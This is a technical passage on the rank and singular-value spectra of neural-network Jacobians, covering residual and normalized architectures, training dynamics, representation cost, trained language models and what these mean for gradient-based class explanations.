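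Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, worked out how small the branch must be. They divide the variance of the weights by the number of blocks, which for a ReLU branch with one matrix is the same as setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{L}$. In the limit of large width and depth, the singular values then follow a distribution that has the same form for any activation function and depends on a single number $c$. This number is the average squared slope of the activation function times the weight variance, with the factors of width and depth taken out. From their formula, the squared singular values have mean $e^c$ and variance $2c\,e^{2c}$, neither of which depends on the number of blocks.

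For ReLU units and a weight variance of $1/(Ln)$, $c$ is 1/2. The measure of significant directions is then $n/2$ at every depth, compared with $n/(2L+1)$ for a plain network. The singular values are not tightly concentrated around one, though smaller weights would bring them closer to it. The simulations of Tarnowski and colleagues already matched the limit with 10 blocks of width 500.

### The sawtooth

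Everett measured how the effective rank changes from block to block in random networks of width 256 and depth 48. Each branch has one matrix that expands the width to 1,024 and another that contracts it back to 256, with ReLUs in between. Without skips, the rank collapses. With a skip around every block, it declines smoothly. With a skip only around every fourth block, it repeatedly falls through four blocks and rises where the skip rejoins.

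The rise seems to contradict the rule that another factor in a matrix product can't raise the exact rank. It doesn't, because the skip adds a matrix. Let $P$ be the Jacobian up to the last junction. Four blocks later the branch has turned it into $B_4B_3B_2B_1P$, which may have lost a good deal of rank, and the skip adds $P$ itself:

$$P + B_4B_3B_2B_1P = (I + B_4B_3B_2B_1)P.$$

The exact rank of this sum is at most that of $P$. The skip can restore directions lost in the latest branch, but not those already missing at the previous junction. The amount of effective rank it restores depends on the size of the branch. At $\beta = 1/\sqrt{48}$, with a skip around every block, the effective rank stays almost constant with depth, whereas at $\beta = 1$ it declines.

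### Short and long paths

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each way through the network, since a path takes either the skip or the branch at every block:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \beta^k S_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_{\ell_1 < \dots < \ell_k} J_{\ell_k} \cdots J_{\ell_1}.$$

Here $S_k$ is the sum over paths that pass through exactly $k$ branches. A path with large $k$ multiplies many branch Jacobians and loses rank much as a plain network does. The path with $k = 0$ is the identity, which has full rank. The rank of the total sum depends on which paths are largest.

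A network of 48 blocks has $2^{48}$ paths, about 280 trillion, but Everett computes each $S_k$ recursively without listing them. The largest contribution comes from paths through only three branches at $\beta = 1$, and from the pure skip path at $\beta = 1/\sqrt{48}$. Even at full branch scale, then, most of the Jacobian's size comes from paths much shorter than the network's depth.

### The branch-to-skip ratio

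Everett compares the two terms of a block by their Frobenius norms, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \beta J_\ell \rVert_F}{\lVert I \rVert_F}.$$

For a ReLU branch with $M$ weight matrices, each initialized at scale $\alpha$, this branch-to-skip ratio is $\beta\alpha^M/\sqrt{2}$ if the entries of the residual stream have a root-mean-square of one. The factor $1/\sqrt{2}$ is there because half the gates are off. Two random networks with the same $\beta\alpha^M$ compute the same function, so doubling the branch scale has the same effect as doubling one weight matrix.

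How the ratio changes with depth depends on where the network normalizes the stream. A normalization layer such as RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square. The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, applied it after the addition, an arrangement that engineers call Post-Norm. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalizes only the input of the branch:

$$\text{Post-Norm: } h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(h_{\ell-1} + \beta f(h_{\ell-1})\bigr), \qquad \text{Pre-Norm: } h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \beta f\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\bigr).$$

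(Either arrangement ends the exact local linearity of a ReLU network. The divisor depends on the input, so the Jacobian can change without any gate flipping. Skip connections on their own preserve the exact formula.)

In a Pre-Norm network, nothing rescales the stream. Each branch adds a vector of roughly fixed length, nearly at right angles to the stream, so the stream's squared length grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The normalization inside the branch divides by this growing length, which shrinks the branch Jacobian by the same factor. When $\beta\alpha^M = 1$, Everett's formulas simplify to $r_\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$. In a Post-Norm network, the stream returns to unit scale after every block and $r_\ell$ stays at $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Without normalization, $r_\ell$ is also constant, because scaling the input of a ReLU branch without biases does not change which ReLUs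 are active or the branch Jacobian.

The table gives the ratio in the last block and the norm of the sum of all the branch Jacobians, relative to the skip. Both follow from these formulas, assuming different branches are uncorrelated.

| Depth | Last ratio, Pre-Norm | Last ratio, Post-Norm | Sum of branches, Pre-Norm | Sum of branches, Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
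| 48 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 13.9 |

At depth 384, Everett measured 2.4 and 14. Accordingly, the effective rank collapses towards zero with Post-Norm and levels off with Pre-Norm. The plateau is not strictly flat, because the squared sum in the Pre-Norm column keeps growing like the logarithm of the depth, but the sum would take nearly 100,000 blocks to reach twice its depth-384 value.

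The evidence strongly suggests that the constant ratio causes the rank collapse under Post-Norm, rather than the projection in RMSNorm's derivative. This projection removes the current direction of the stream, and under Post-Norm every path passes through it. Everett tested its effect by treating the divisor as a constant when computing the Jacobian, which eliminates the projection without changing the network's output. The rank still collapsed. Across her settings, the projection accounted for at most 0.4% of full rank, or one direction in 256. Networks without normalization also lost rank at the same rate as Post-Norm networks.

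### Why the square root of depth appears

At initialization, the effective rank depends on the scales and the depth only through the product $\beta\alpha^M\sqrt{L}$. For each depth, Everett found the value of $\beta\alpha^M$ that keeps the effective rank at 40, 50 or 60% of the width. That value fell with depth as a power law, with exponents between −0.49 and −0.52 for Post-Norm and between −0.46 and −0.57 for Pre-Norm. Plotted against $\beta\alpha^M\sqrt{L}$, the measurements at all depths lie on one curve for each normalization placement. She used a single random draw of weights and input for these measurements, so the agreement across many depths is stronger evidence than any one point.

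Her explanation is a heuristic based on counting paths. There are about $L^k/k!$ paths through $k$ branches, and each has a size of about $(\beta\alpha^M)^k$ relative to the skip. If the paths point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like a random walk, with the square root of their number:

$$\frac{(\beta\alpha^M\sqrt{L})^k}{\sqrt{k!}}.$$

Each passage through a branch therefore contributes a factor of $\sqrt{L}$. For Pre-Norm, the shrinking ratios change the formula, but the result still depends only on the same product. The argument assumes that the important paths are short and uncorrelated, and that the shape of each path sum does not otherwise depend on depth. The argument does not give the shape of the rank curve, and Everett reports that a simple model of the spectrum failed to reproduce that shape.

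For small ratios, the formula of Tarnowski and colleagues supports the same conclusion more rigorously. In it, $c$ is the sum of the squared branch-to-skip ratios over all blocks, which equals $Lr^2$ when all $L$ blocks have the same ratio $r$. The entire distribution of singular values then depends only on $r\sqrt{L}$. But the derivation assumes that each ratio shrinks to zero as the number of blocks grows, so it doesn't cover a Post-Norm network with a ratio of 0.71 in every block. For that network, the evidence for the square root comes from Everett's measurements.

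### Does low rank stop a network from learning?

Everett tested whether the rank at initialization affects training, using networks of width 256 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. She varied the depth and initialization scale and recorded the best accuracy over a range of learning rates. Every Pre-Norm network began with an effective rank above 20% of its width and trained successfully. In Post-Norm networks with an initial effective rank of only 1–2% of the width, or about three to five directions, accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. At $\alpha = 1$, for instance, the best accuracy was 18% at depth 192 and at chance level at depth 384.

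Problems with the learning rate appeared earlier. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the Post-Norm networks reached at least 50% accuracy at every depth, but the largest usable learning rate fell from 0.01 to about 0.00003.

Everett acknowledges that the experiment establishes only a correlation, on an easy task. The ratio that lowers the rank also changes how errors travel back through the network, so low rank may not be the cause of the failure. In a second experiment, she used networks with only one matrix per branch. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, they push the stream in the same direction at every block of these networks, and the representations of different inputs converge until their effective rank is about two. With Pre-Norm, these networks still trained as well as networks with two matrices per branch, to within a percentage point, at depths up to 1,000. This result concerns the rank of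 the representations, not the rank of the Jacobian, but it shows that a severe loss of rank at initialization does not always prevent training.

### How wide a branch must be

The second matrix in a branch keeps the representations apart by turning each block's push in a different random direction. The width between the two matrices matters for the branch Jacobian itself, which is

$$J_f = W_{\text{down}}\, D\, W_{\text{up}}.$$

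Here $W_{\text{up}}$ maps the $d$ coordinates of the stream to $m$ hidden units, and the gate matrix $D$ zeroes the rows of the units that are off. About $m/2$ rows remain, and they can span the $d$ input dimensions only if $m/2 \ge d$. The threshold for a full-rank ReLU branch is therefore $m/d = 2$, but it is sharp only for very wide networks. At exactly $m = 2d$, the number of active units fluctuates around $d$ and falls below it in nearly half of random draws.

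Full rank at the threshold is also fragile, because the smallest singular value of the surviving rows is close to zero. The largest singular value of these rows is 5.8 times the smallest at the fourfold expansion that transformers commonly use, and 3.0 times at eightfold expansion. Everett notes that the complete branch Jacobian is still badly conditioned, because $W_{\text{down}}$ acts on the surviving directions like a square random matrix. The branch Jacobian's effective rank rises with the width, so a wider branch raises the level at which the rank of a Pre-Norm network settles but does not change the dependence on $\sqrt{L}$.

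### What high rank costs

Extra width costs parameters. A small branch-to-skip ratio has a less obvious price, because a block close to the identity keeps the rank by computing little. If only the shortest paths matter, the Jacobian is approximately

$$J \approx I + \beta \sum_\ell J_\ell,$$

and each block contributes separately, without building on the others. The network then resembles an ensemble of shallow networks. For a gradient explanation, a Jacobian close to the identity passes the weights of the output layer back almost unchanged. The explanations of different classes remain distinct, but mostly because their output weights differ, and they reveal little about the blocks in between.

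Everett cites findings consistent with this account, including that engineers can remove single deep layers from trained Pre-Norm language models with little loss. Many leading models also keep $\beta = 1$, although $1/\sqrt{L}$ would preserve more rank, which suggests that a strong branch is useful. However, she does not measure how well layers learn to work together, and she allows that neighbouring layers might learn to do so step by step without long gradient paths, so the drawback is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

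### From random to trained weights

Everett measured rank only in networks at initialization. On trained models, she tested only some of the assumptions behind her explanations, using the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of GPT-2. Before training, the branch Jacobians of different blocks were uncorrelated, as the path-counting argument assumes, and their sum had exactly the predicted size. After training, their average correlation was 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one, and the sums were 1.78 and 2.23 times the predicted size. If the branches had been perfectly aligned, the sums would have been 3.26 and 4.59 times the predicted size.

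Everett describes this as a mild violation, but it would matter more in deeper models. If the average correlation stayed at 0.15, the sum of the branches would eventually grow in proportion to the depth rather than its square root, and this change would begin well before 100 layers. Unlike her random networks, GPT-2 also has attention layers, which exchange information between words, and a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU.

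Everett's prediction of how a branch's effective rank rises with its width relies on a different assumption, that $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are not systematically aligned with each other. In the larger trained model, this held for most directions, with alignment averaging 0.96 times what independent random matrices would show. A few extreme directions were more strongly aligned.

The residual stream grew faster in the trained models than at initialization, and most of the growth came in the last blocks. Everett infers that training pushes the deep layers towards the skip connection and away from rank collapse. This inference is about the size of the branches, not the spectrum of the whole Jacobian. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examined a language model in which the effective rank of the whole Jacobian fell sharply during training.

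## Trained networks

Training makes the weights in each layer depend on the other layers and on the data, so the theory of independent random matrices no longer applies. Two lines of theory predict that training separates the singular values of the Jacobian further. According to the first, large singular values grow faster than small ones during gradient descent. According to the second, a deep network needs larger weights to represent a function whose Jacobian has higher rank.

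### Why large singular values grow faster

Leave out the ReLUs for a moment, so that $J = W_L \cdots W_1$. Suppose also that the layers are aligned, meaning that the direction one layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most, and likewise for the weaker directions. Each singular value of $J$ is then a product of one stretch factor per layer, $s = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_L$. Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $s$ rises. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each factor at the rate $g$ times the derivative of $s$ with respect to that factor, which is $s/a_\ell$. If all the factors are equal, each is $s^{1/L}$, and the changes add up to

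$$\frac{ds}{dt} = g \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\frac{s}{a_\ell}\right)^2 = g\,L\,s^{2-2/L}.$$

Haas and colleagues credit this law to a 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues on linear networks, and extend it to networks whose gates stay fixed during training. The law is exact if the layers start balanced, which in a network without gates means $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} = W_\ell W_\ell^\top$. Balanced layers have equal singular values and matching singular directions, and gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps them balanced.

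For two singular values with the same constant $g$, one initially twice as large as the other, the table gives the smaller value when the larger reaches 1.

| Depth | Starting from 0.2 and 0.1 | Starting from 0.02 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Infinite | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With one layer, both values grow by the same amount, so the difference between them soon becomes small relative to their size. With two layers, they grow by the same percentage. With three or more, the larger value grows by a higher percentage, so the ratio of the smaller to the larger falls. Most of this effect is present at depth 10, because the exponent $2 - 2/L$ never exceeds 2. Beyond that, depth matters mainly because the values start further apart in a deeper random network, since their Lyapunov exponents differ.

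In practice, $g$ drops to zero once a direction fits the data, because a larger $s$ no longer lowers the loss. The smaller singular values can then catch up if the task requires them. The growth law therefore determines the order in which directions grow, but how many eventually grow depends on the task and on when training stops.

### Alignment without balanced layers

Ordinary initialization draws each layer independently, so the layers are not balanced. Haas and colleagues argue that well-separated singular values can align the directions instead. Split the Jacobian into $J = AB$, where $B$ contains the layers near the input and $A$ the later ones. If $A$ stretches one direction far more than the others, almost any vector coming out of $B$ leaves $A$ along the same line. For example, let

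$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading output direction of $A$ is the horizontal axis. The leading output direction of $B$ is 58° from that axis, and that of the product $AB$ is 5.8° from it. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 reduces the angle for $AB$ to 0.6°.

The alignment theorem generalizes this example. As the ratios of consecutive singular values of $A$ tend to zero, the leading output directions of $AB$ converge to those of $A$, with errors that shrink in proportion to the ratios. (In coordinates where the input directions of $A$ are the axes, the printed theorem requires the first columns of $B$ to be linearly independent. The proof needs this of the first rows. An invertible $B$ satisfies both conditions.)

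Haas and colleagues tested the alignment on random products without gates, split in the middle. They computed the dot products between the output directions of $A$ and those of $J$, and measured how concentrated the resulting table is around its diagonal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.26 at depth 2, 0.49 at depth 10 and 0.84 at depth 20. A high score does not require the directions to match one by one, because entries near the diagonal count almost as much as entries on it. At these depths, neighbouring singular values are still close together, and their directions mix.

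To recover the growth law without balance, Haas and colleagues make two assumptions. The $k$-th singular value of any partial product of $m$ layers is $e^{m\gamma_k + \delta_k}$, and all partial products share the relevant singular directions of $J$. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} \approx g_k\, e^{(2+2/L)\delta_k}\, L\, s_k^{2-2/L}.$$

This is the balanced law with one extra factor. Haas and colleagues describe the factor as a global scaling, but $\delta_k$ can differ between singular values and change during training, so it could strengthen or weaken the advantage of the large ones. They call the derivation illustrative and its assumptions deliberately strong, and they state that their theorems on separation and alignment are "not chained into a fully rigorous training-time statement". A proof would have to show that the two assumptions hold throughout training.

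Haas and colleagues trained networks that keep one fixed set of gates for all inputs, so each network is a linear function of its input. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gates differ between inputs and change as the weights change. One of the fixed-gate networks, with depth 10 and width 64, learned a random linear map of rank 10. The network's leading singular values separated during training, and only the top ones moved far from where they started. The growth law reproduced the shape of the largest singular value's trajectory after they fitted the scale factor to the measured curve.

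They trained another network, with ten hidden layers of width 128, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The singular values of the product of its hidden layers ended up in two clusters, and their logarithms still changed linearly with depth. The alignment also became stronger and extended to later layers. One would expect a gap in the spectrum from a task with ten classes, because the loss depends on the hidden layers only through an output matrix with ten rows, so at any moment its gradient with respect to their product has rank at most ten. In both experiments, then, the task is enough to explain the small number of directions, without depth.

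### What a direction costs in weights

Engineers usually train with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studied the smallest sum with which a network of depth $L$ can represent a given function $f$. This minimum is the representation cost $R(f; L)$. For a linear function with matrix $A$, the cheapest network spreads each stretch evenly over its layers, and

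$$R(A; L) = L \sum_{i=1}^{\operatorname{rank} A} s_i^{2/L}.$$

A singular value of 10 adds 10 to the minimum squared weight norm per layer at depth 2, 1.58 at depth 10 and 1.05 at depth 100. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01, 0.40 and 0.91 at the same depths. In a very deep network, a direction that hardly affects the output therefore adds nearly as much as a strong one, and the total per layer approaches the rank of $A$.

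For piecewise-linear functions Jacot defines two kinds of rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of $J(x)$ at any input where the derivative exists. The bottleneck rank is the smallest $k$ for which $f$ splits into two piecewise-linear steps, one that reduces the input to $k$ numbers and one that computes the output from them. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of such a function passes through $k$ dimensions, so the Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank. For a bounded set of inputs and sufficiently wide networks, Jacot proves that

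$$\operatorname{Rank}_J(f) \;\le\; \lim_{L\to\infty} \frac{R(f;L)}{L} \;\le\; \operatorname{Rank}_{BN}(f).$$

The lower bound comes from the Jacobian at a single input, $J(x)$, which is a product of weight matrices and gates. Gates can only remove weights, so the network's sum of squared weights is at least the smallest sum with which a linear network can compute $J(x)$. The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers reduce the input to $k$ non-negative numbers, whose middle layers pass those numbers on, and whose last few layers compute the output. ReLUs leave non-negative numbers unchanged, so each middle layer needs only $k$ weights of 1. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

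The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ. Let $\operatorname{clip}(t)$ restrict $t$ to the interval from −1 to 1, and let $f(x_1, x_2) = (\operatorname{clip}(x_1), \operatorname{clip}(x_2))$, which needs only two ReLUs per coordinate. Take inputs from a square ring around the origin, where the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ lies between 1 and 2. At least one coordinate is clipped everywhere inside the ring, so the Jacobian rank is 1. For example, the output depends only on $x_2$ to the right of the hole and only on $x_1$ above it. But $f$ leaves every point on the edge of the hole unchanged, and this edge is a closed loop. Any continuous function from a loop to a line gives two points the same value, so one number is not enough to compute the output, and the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot (2023) makes the same point with a circle in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*.

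A network whose Jacobian has rank one at every input may still rely on more than one feature, because the input direction that affects its output can differ between linear regions.

### Why the rank does not fall to one

A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line where no two of them coincide, and then follows a path that visits the required outputs in order. Jacot concludes that, for squared error with weight decay, the best solution at large depth has a cost per layer of at most $1 + C_N/L$, where $C_N$ depends on the $N$ training examples. This forces the second singular value of the Jacobian to be tiny at every input:

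$$s_2(J(x)) \le \left(\frac{1 + C_N/L}{2}\right)^{L/2}.$$

At great depth the bound halves with every two additional layers, whatever the task.

The catch is in $C_N$. If the true outputs vary in $k > 1$ dimensions, a single path through $N$ of them has a length that grows like $N^{1-1/k}$. For 10,000 points spread over a square, it is of the order of 100 times the side of the square. The inputs stay within a bounded set, so the function must be very steep somewhere, and steepness costs weights. The 2023 paper quantifies this by expanding the representation cost for large depth:

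$$R(f; L) = L\,R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f) + \frac{1}{L}R^{(2)}(f) + \dots$$

The leading term contains the rank, and the first correction, $R^{(1)}$, measures irregularity. Wherever the Jacobian has rank $R^{(0)}$, $R^{(1)}$ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values. For a rank-one function that fits the data, $R^{(1)}$ grows at least like $2(1 - 1/k)\ln N$. In linear networks, $R^{(2)}$ also keeps the hidden representations from diverging, but Jacot gives a counterexample for ReLU networks.

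With 60,000 examples of a two-dimensional task, the irregularity term is about 11, while lowering the rank from two to one reduces the total by about one unit per layer. Ignoring constants, which could be large, the rank-one solution has the lower total somewhere beyond ten layers. The correction alone would then not keep the rank at two in very deep networks.

Jacot reports never having seen gradient descent find a solution that fits the data with too low a rank, though solutions with too high a rank were common. Training may avoid the steep rank-one solutions because they lie in narrow minima, where steps of ordinary size overshoot. Jacot proves a version of this for rank one, but it remains open why training also avoids ranks between one and the true value.

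In Jacot's experiments, the rank fell in steps as depth increased. On synthetic data of rank 2, networks within a range of depths reached the same rank, and the squared norm of their weights grew linearly with depth, with a slope equal to that rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights went to zero. Jacot measured the Jacobian's rank indirectly, by counting the singular values above 0.1 in the middle weight matrix. The Jacobian is a product that includes this matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the matrix's rank.

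A network of depth 25 learned to predict how the loss of a small optimization problem would develop from a given starting vector. This development depends almost entirely on two numbers, the vector's position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis. The weight matrices in the middle of the network had two dominant singular values, matching the count of numbers the prediction mainly depends on.

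Training can also approach the final rank from below. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that networks that start near zero weights, a saddle point where the gradient vanishes, leave that saddle point with most layers close to rank one, apart from possibly a few near the input. The paper conjectures that the bottleneck rank then rises step by step.

### Infinitely deep residual networks

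In Jacot's argument, the bias towards low rank comes from the weight norm that layers need to pass numbers on unchanged. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that residual networks can also have this bias, even though their skip connections pass numbers on without adding to the norm. It can arise through the matrices that map the input into the residual stream and the stream to the output. Small input and output matrices add little to the norm, but the blocks must then amplify the signal to compensate, and each direction they amplify adds to the norm.

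Let $\lambda$ be the penalty on the weights in the blocks relative to the penalty on the input and output matrices. For an infinitely deep linear network with two matrices per block, a singular value $s$ of the whole map costs

$$s \ \text{ if } s \le \lambda, \qquad \lambda\left(1 + \ln\frac{s}{\lambda}\right) \ \text{ if } s > \lambda.$$

For large $\lambda$, the total cost is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. For small $\lambda$, it is nearly proportional to the rank. At $\lambda = 0.01$, for instance, singular values of 0.1 and 10 contribute 0.033 and 0.079 to the cost, so a value a hundred times larger adds only 2.4 times as much. Boix-Adsera proves that for ReLU networks, the suitably scaled cost lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank as the depth goes to infinity and $\lambda$ then goes to zero.

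Equal weight decay on all matrices corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in this formula, which lies between the two extremes. The result therefore shows that skip connections do not rule out a bias towards low rank, but it does not establish a strong bias under ordinary training settings. The model also has no normalization layers.

### Spectra of trained language models

Some of the few recent measurements of whole Jacobians after training were made on language models. Most of these models use normalization and smooth activation functions, so they are not exactly linear around an input.

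*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* measures how a change in the stream at one layer affects its final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all layers together, out of 4,096 dimensions. The all-layer figure for a 42-layer Gemma model is 5.9. The paper computes the entropy from squared singular values, which makes these figures lower than the effective rank defined earlier.

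The paper also reports values before training for OLMo, a model with published training checkpoints. The effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 at the start to about 42 after 1.41 million steps, a factor of eight. The paper describes the fall as two orders of magnitude. That figure matches a comparison of the trained stack with a single untrained layer, which had an effective rank of about 4,006. This comparison combines the effect of depth with that of training.

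The paper overstates its result when it says the low effective rank limits how many independent features one forward pass can carry from input to output. Effective rank does not count directions, so many weak directions may still carry information. The strong directions may also differ between inputs, as they do in the clipping example.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also found very low-dimensional spectra in models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The leading singular vectors often corresponded to concepts related to the predicted word. But Golden altered the gradient computation so that the resulting matrix, multiplied by the input, would reproduce the model's output almost exactly. This "detached" Jacobian is generally not the matrix of partial derivatives. For example, if $x^2$ is written as $x \cdot x$ and one factor is held constant, the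 slope at $x = 3$ is 3, which multiplied by the input gives the correct output of 9, but the true derivative is 6.

The two versions agree for a ReLU because its gate is already constant near the input. They differ for smooth activations and normalization, so Golden's spectra describe a matrix that reproduces the prediction, but do not show how the model responds to a changed input.

### Derivatives with respect to the weights

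Some studies of "the Jacobian" of a trained network concern the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters rather than its inputs. This parameter Jacobian describes how a training step changes the outputs. Multiplying it by its transpose gives the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example affects the outputs for others. A network with one output has an input Jacobian of rank at most one, but its kernel over 1,000 training examples can have rank 1,000.

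The two matrices can also develop differently, so low rank in one is not evidence of low rank in the other. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) found that the effective rank of the tangent kernel fell early in training and then rose by varying amounts. The paper relates the later rise to the number of features the network learns.

In the balanced linear network, the factor $L\,s^{2-2/L}$ in the growth law is the squared length of the derivative of $s$ with respect to the layers' stretch factors. This factor increases with $s$, so training changes $s$ faster in directions to which the output is already sensitive. For the same reason, the steep functions that fit data with too low a rank have large tangent kernels, which is why Jacot expects their minima to be narrow.

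### Whether low rank comes from the task or from depth

If the correct output varies in $k$ independent directions around an input, a network that reproduces this variation needs a Jacobian of rank at least $k$ there. The rank can be lower only if the network fits the training examples without matching the correct function between them. Depth and weight decay affect how close the rank gets to $k$, and in theory they can push it below $k$.

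Jacot (2022) trained networks on four S-shaped classes placed side by side in the plane, a layout that allows a single number to determine the class. Networks with two layers produced points where three classes met. Such points cannot occur if the classification depends on a single number, because a point on a line borders at most two classes. Networks with nine layers produced no such points, which is consistent with a one-dimensional solution.

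Changing the depth while keeping the task fixed helps to show whether the task or the depth causes the low rank. A rank that stays the same over a range of depths, as on Jacot's synthetic data, points to the task, and one that keeps falling as layers are added points to depth. Changing the labels is another check. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the effective rank of weight matrices fell during training, and that the middle layers had a lower effective rank throughout, which was not the case with random labels. This suggests that regularities in the data contributed to the low rank, but the comparison concerns individual weight matrices, whose effective rank does not determine that of the Jacobian.

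In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025), stronger weight decay lowered the average stable rank of the weight matrices, even in networks with few layers and many classification errors.

For language models, nobody knows the minimum number of directions the task requires. In OLMo, stacking the layers had already reduced the effective rank from 4,006 to 326 before training, a factor of about 12, so the task cannot explain this part of the reduction. Training reduced the rank by a further factor of eight, which may reflect the structure of language, weight decay or the faster growth of large singular values.

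## Explaining several classes of one classifier

Gradient heatmaps for two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", look alike if the network's Jacobian is close enough to rank one. How close it must be depends on the number of classes. Maps that look alike can still be correct.

### When two gradients are nearly parallel

The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as a sum of rank-one pieces:

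$$J = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of logits. The gradient of logit $k$ is row $k$ of this sum,

$$g_k = s_1 u_{1k}\, v_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} s_i u_{ik}\, v_i .$$

The number $u_{1k}$ is the logit's loading on the first direction. The remaining terms are at right angles to $v_1$. None of their singular values exceeds $s_2$, and the squared loadings of one logit sum to at most one, so together these terms have a length of at most $s_2\sqrt{1-u_{1k}^2}$. The angle $\theta_k$ between $g_k$ and the line through $v_1$ therefore satisfies

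$$\tan\theta_k \;\le\; \frac{s_2}{s_1}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-u_{1k}^2}}{|u_{1k}|}.$$

Two gradients are within $\theta_k + \theta_l$ of being parallel, or of being exactly opposite if their loadings have different signs.

A small ratio $s_2/s_1$ is thus not enough. With two classes that load equally, the second factor is 1, and a first singular value 5.7 times the second keeps each gradient within 10° of the line. With 1,000 classes, a typical loading is only about 0.03, and the first singular value must be almost 180 times the second to give the same guarantee. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of a logit's loading outside the first direction falls on the second. If a logit loads equally on all directions, $\tan\theta_k$ is exactly $\sqrt{\operatorname{srank}(J) - 1}$, so a stable rank of 1.03 corresponds to 10°. The random plain network of width 128 and depth 20 is far from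 meeting either condition, since its second singular value is roughly 0.86 of the first.

In the two-input example network, the first singular value at $x = (2,1)$ is three times the second, and both logits have equal weight on the first singular direction. The bound therefore puts each logit's gradient within 18.4° of the line. The gradients are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which are 36.9° apart, the largest angle the bound allows.

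The maps from gradient × input are also parallel if the Jacobian has rank one, but if it is only close to rank one, they can point in very different directions. For example, the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ are 11° apart, but on an input of $(0.1, 10)$ they give the scores $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, which point in almost opposite directions. At $x$, multiplying by the input instead brings the two maps closer together, to $(6,1)$ and $(6,-1)$, which are 19° apart.

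### Parallel maps can be correct

At $x' = (1,2)$, the parallel maps $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$ are accurate, because both logits depend only on the sum of the inputs. An explanation that highlighted different features for the two classes would be wrong.

The classes differ in the size of their response. Raising the sum by one unit adds 2 to the first logit and 1 to the second, which favours the first class. Scaling each heatmap's colours to its own largest score removes this information. Drawing both maps on a common scale, with signs, would keep it. When the Jacobian has rank one, the class gradients differ only in their loadings $u_{1k}$.

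### A term that all logits share

At $x$ the two gradients differ, but the leading direction, $x_1$, does not affect the choice between the classes. A gradient of the logits can thus describe the logits accurately and still explain little about the decision.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this problem can be made as large as one likes. Add the same function $a(x)$ to every logit. In the softmax,

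$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + a}} = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

the factor $e^a$ cancels, so every probability stays the same at every input. The Jacobian of the logits, however, becomes

$$\tilde J = J + \mathbf{1}\,\nabla a^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every row gains the same vector. This changes the exact rank by at most one, in either direction, but its effect on the singular values has no such limit. For $C$ classes,

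$$s_1(\tilde J) \ge \sqrt{C}\,\lVert\nabla a\rVert - s_1(J), \qquad s_2(\tilde J) \le s_1(J).$$

As the shared term grows, the first singular value grows with it and the second stays bounded, so the Jacobian approaches rank one.

In the example network, adding 10 to both outgoing weights of the first hidden unit adds $10(x_1+x_2)$ to both logits wherever that unit is active. The result is an ordinary ReLU network of the same shape.

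| At $x = (2,1)$ | Original | With the shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 7 and 5 | 37 and 35 |
| Probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Gradients | $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ | $(13,11)$ and $(13,9)$ |
| Gradient × input | $(6,1)$ and $(6,-1)$ | $(26,11)$ and $(26,9)$ |
| Ratio of singular values | 3 | 20.7 |
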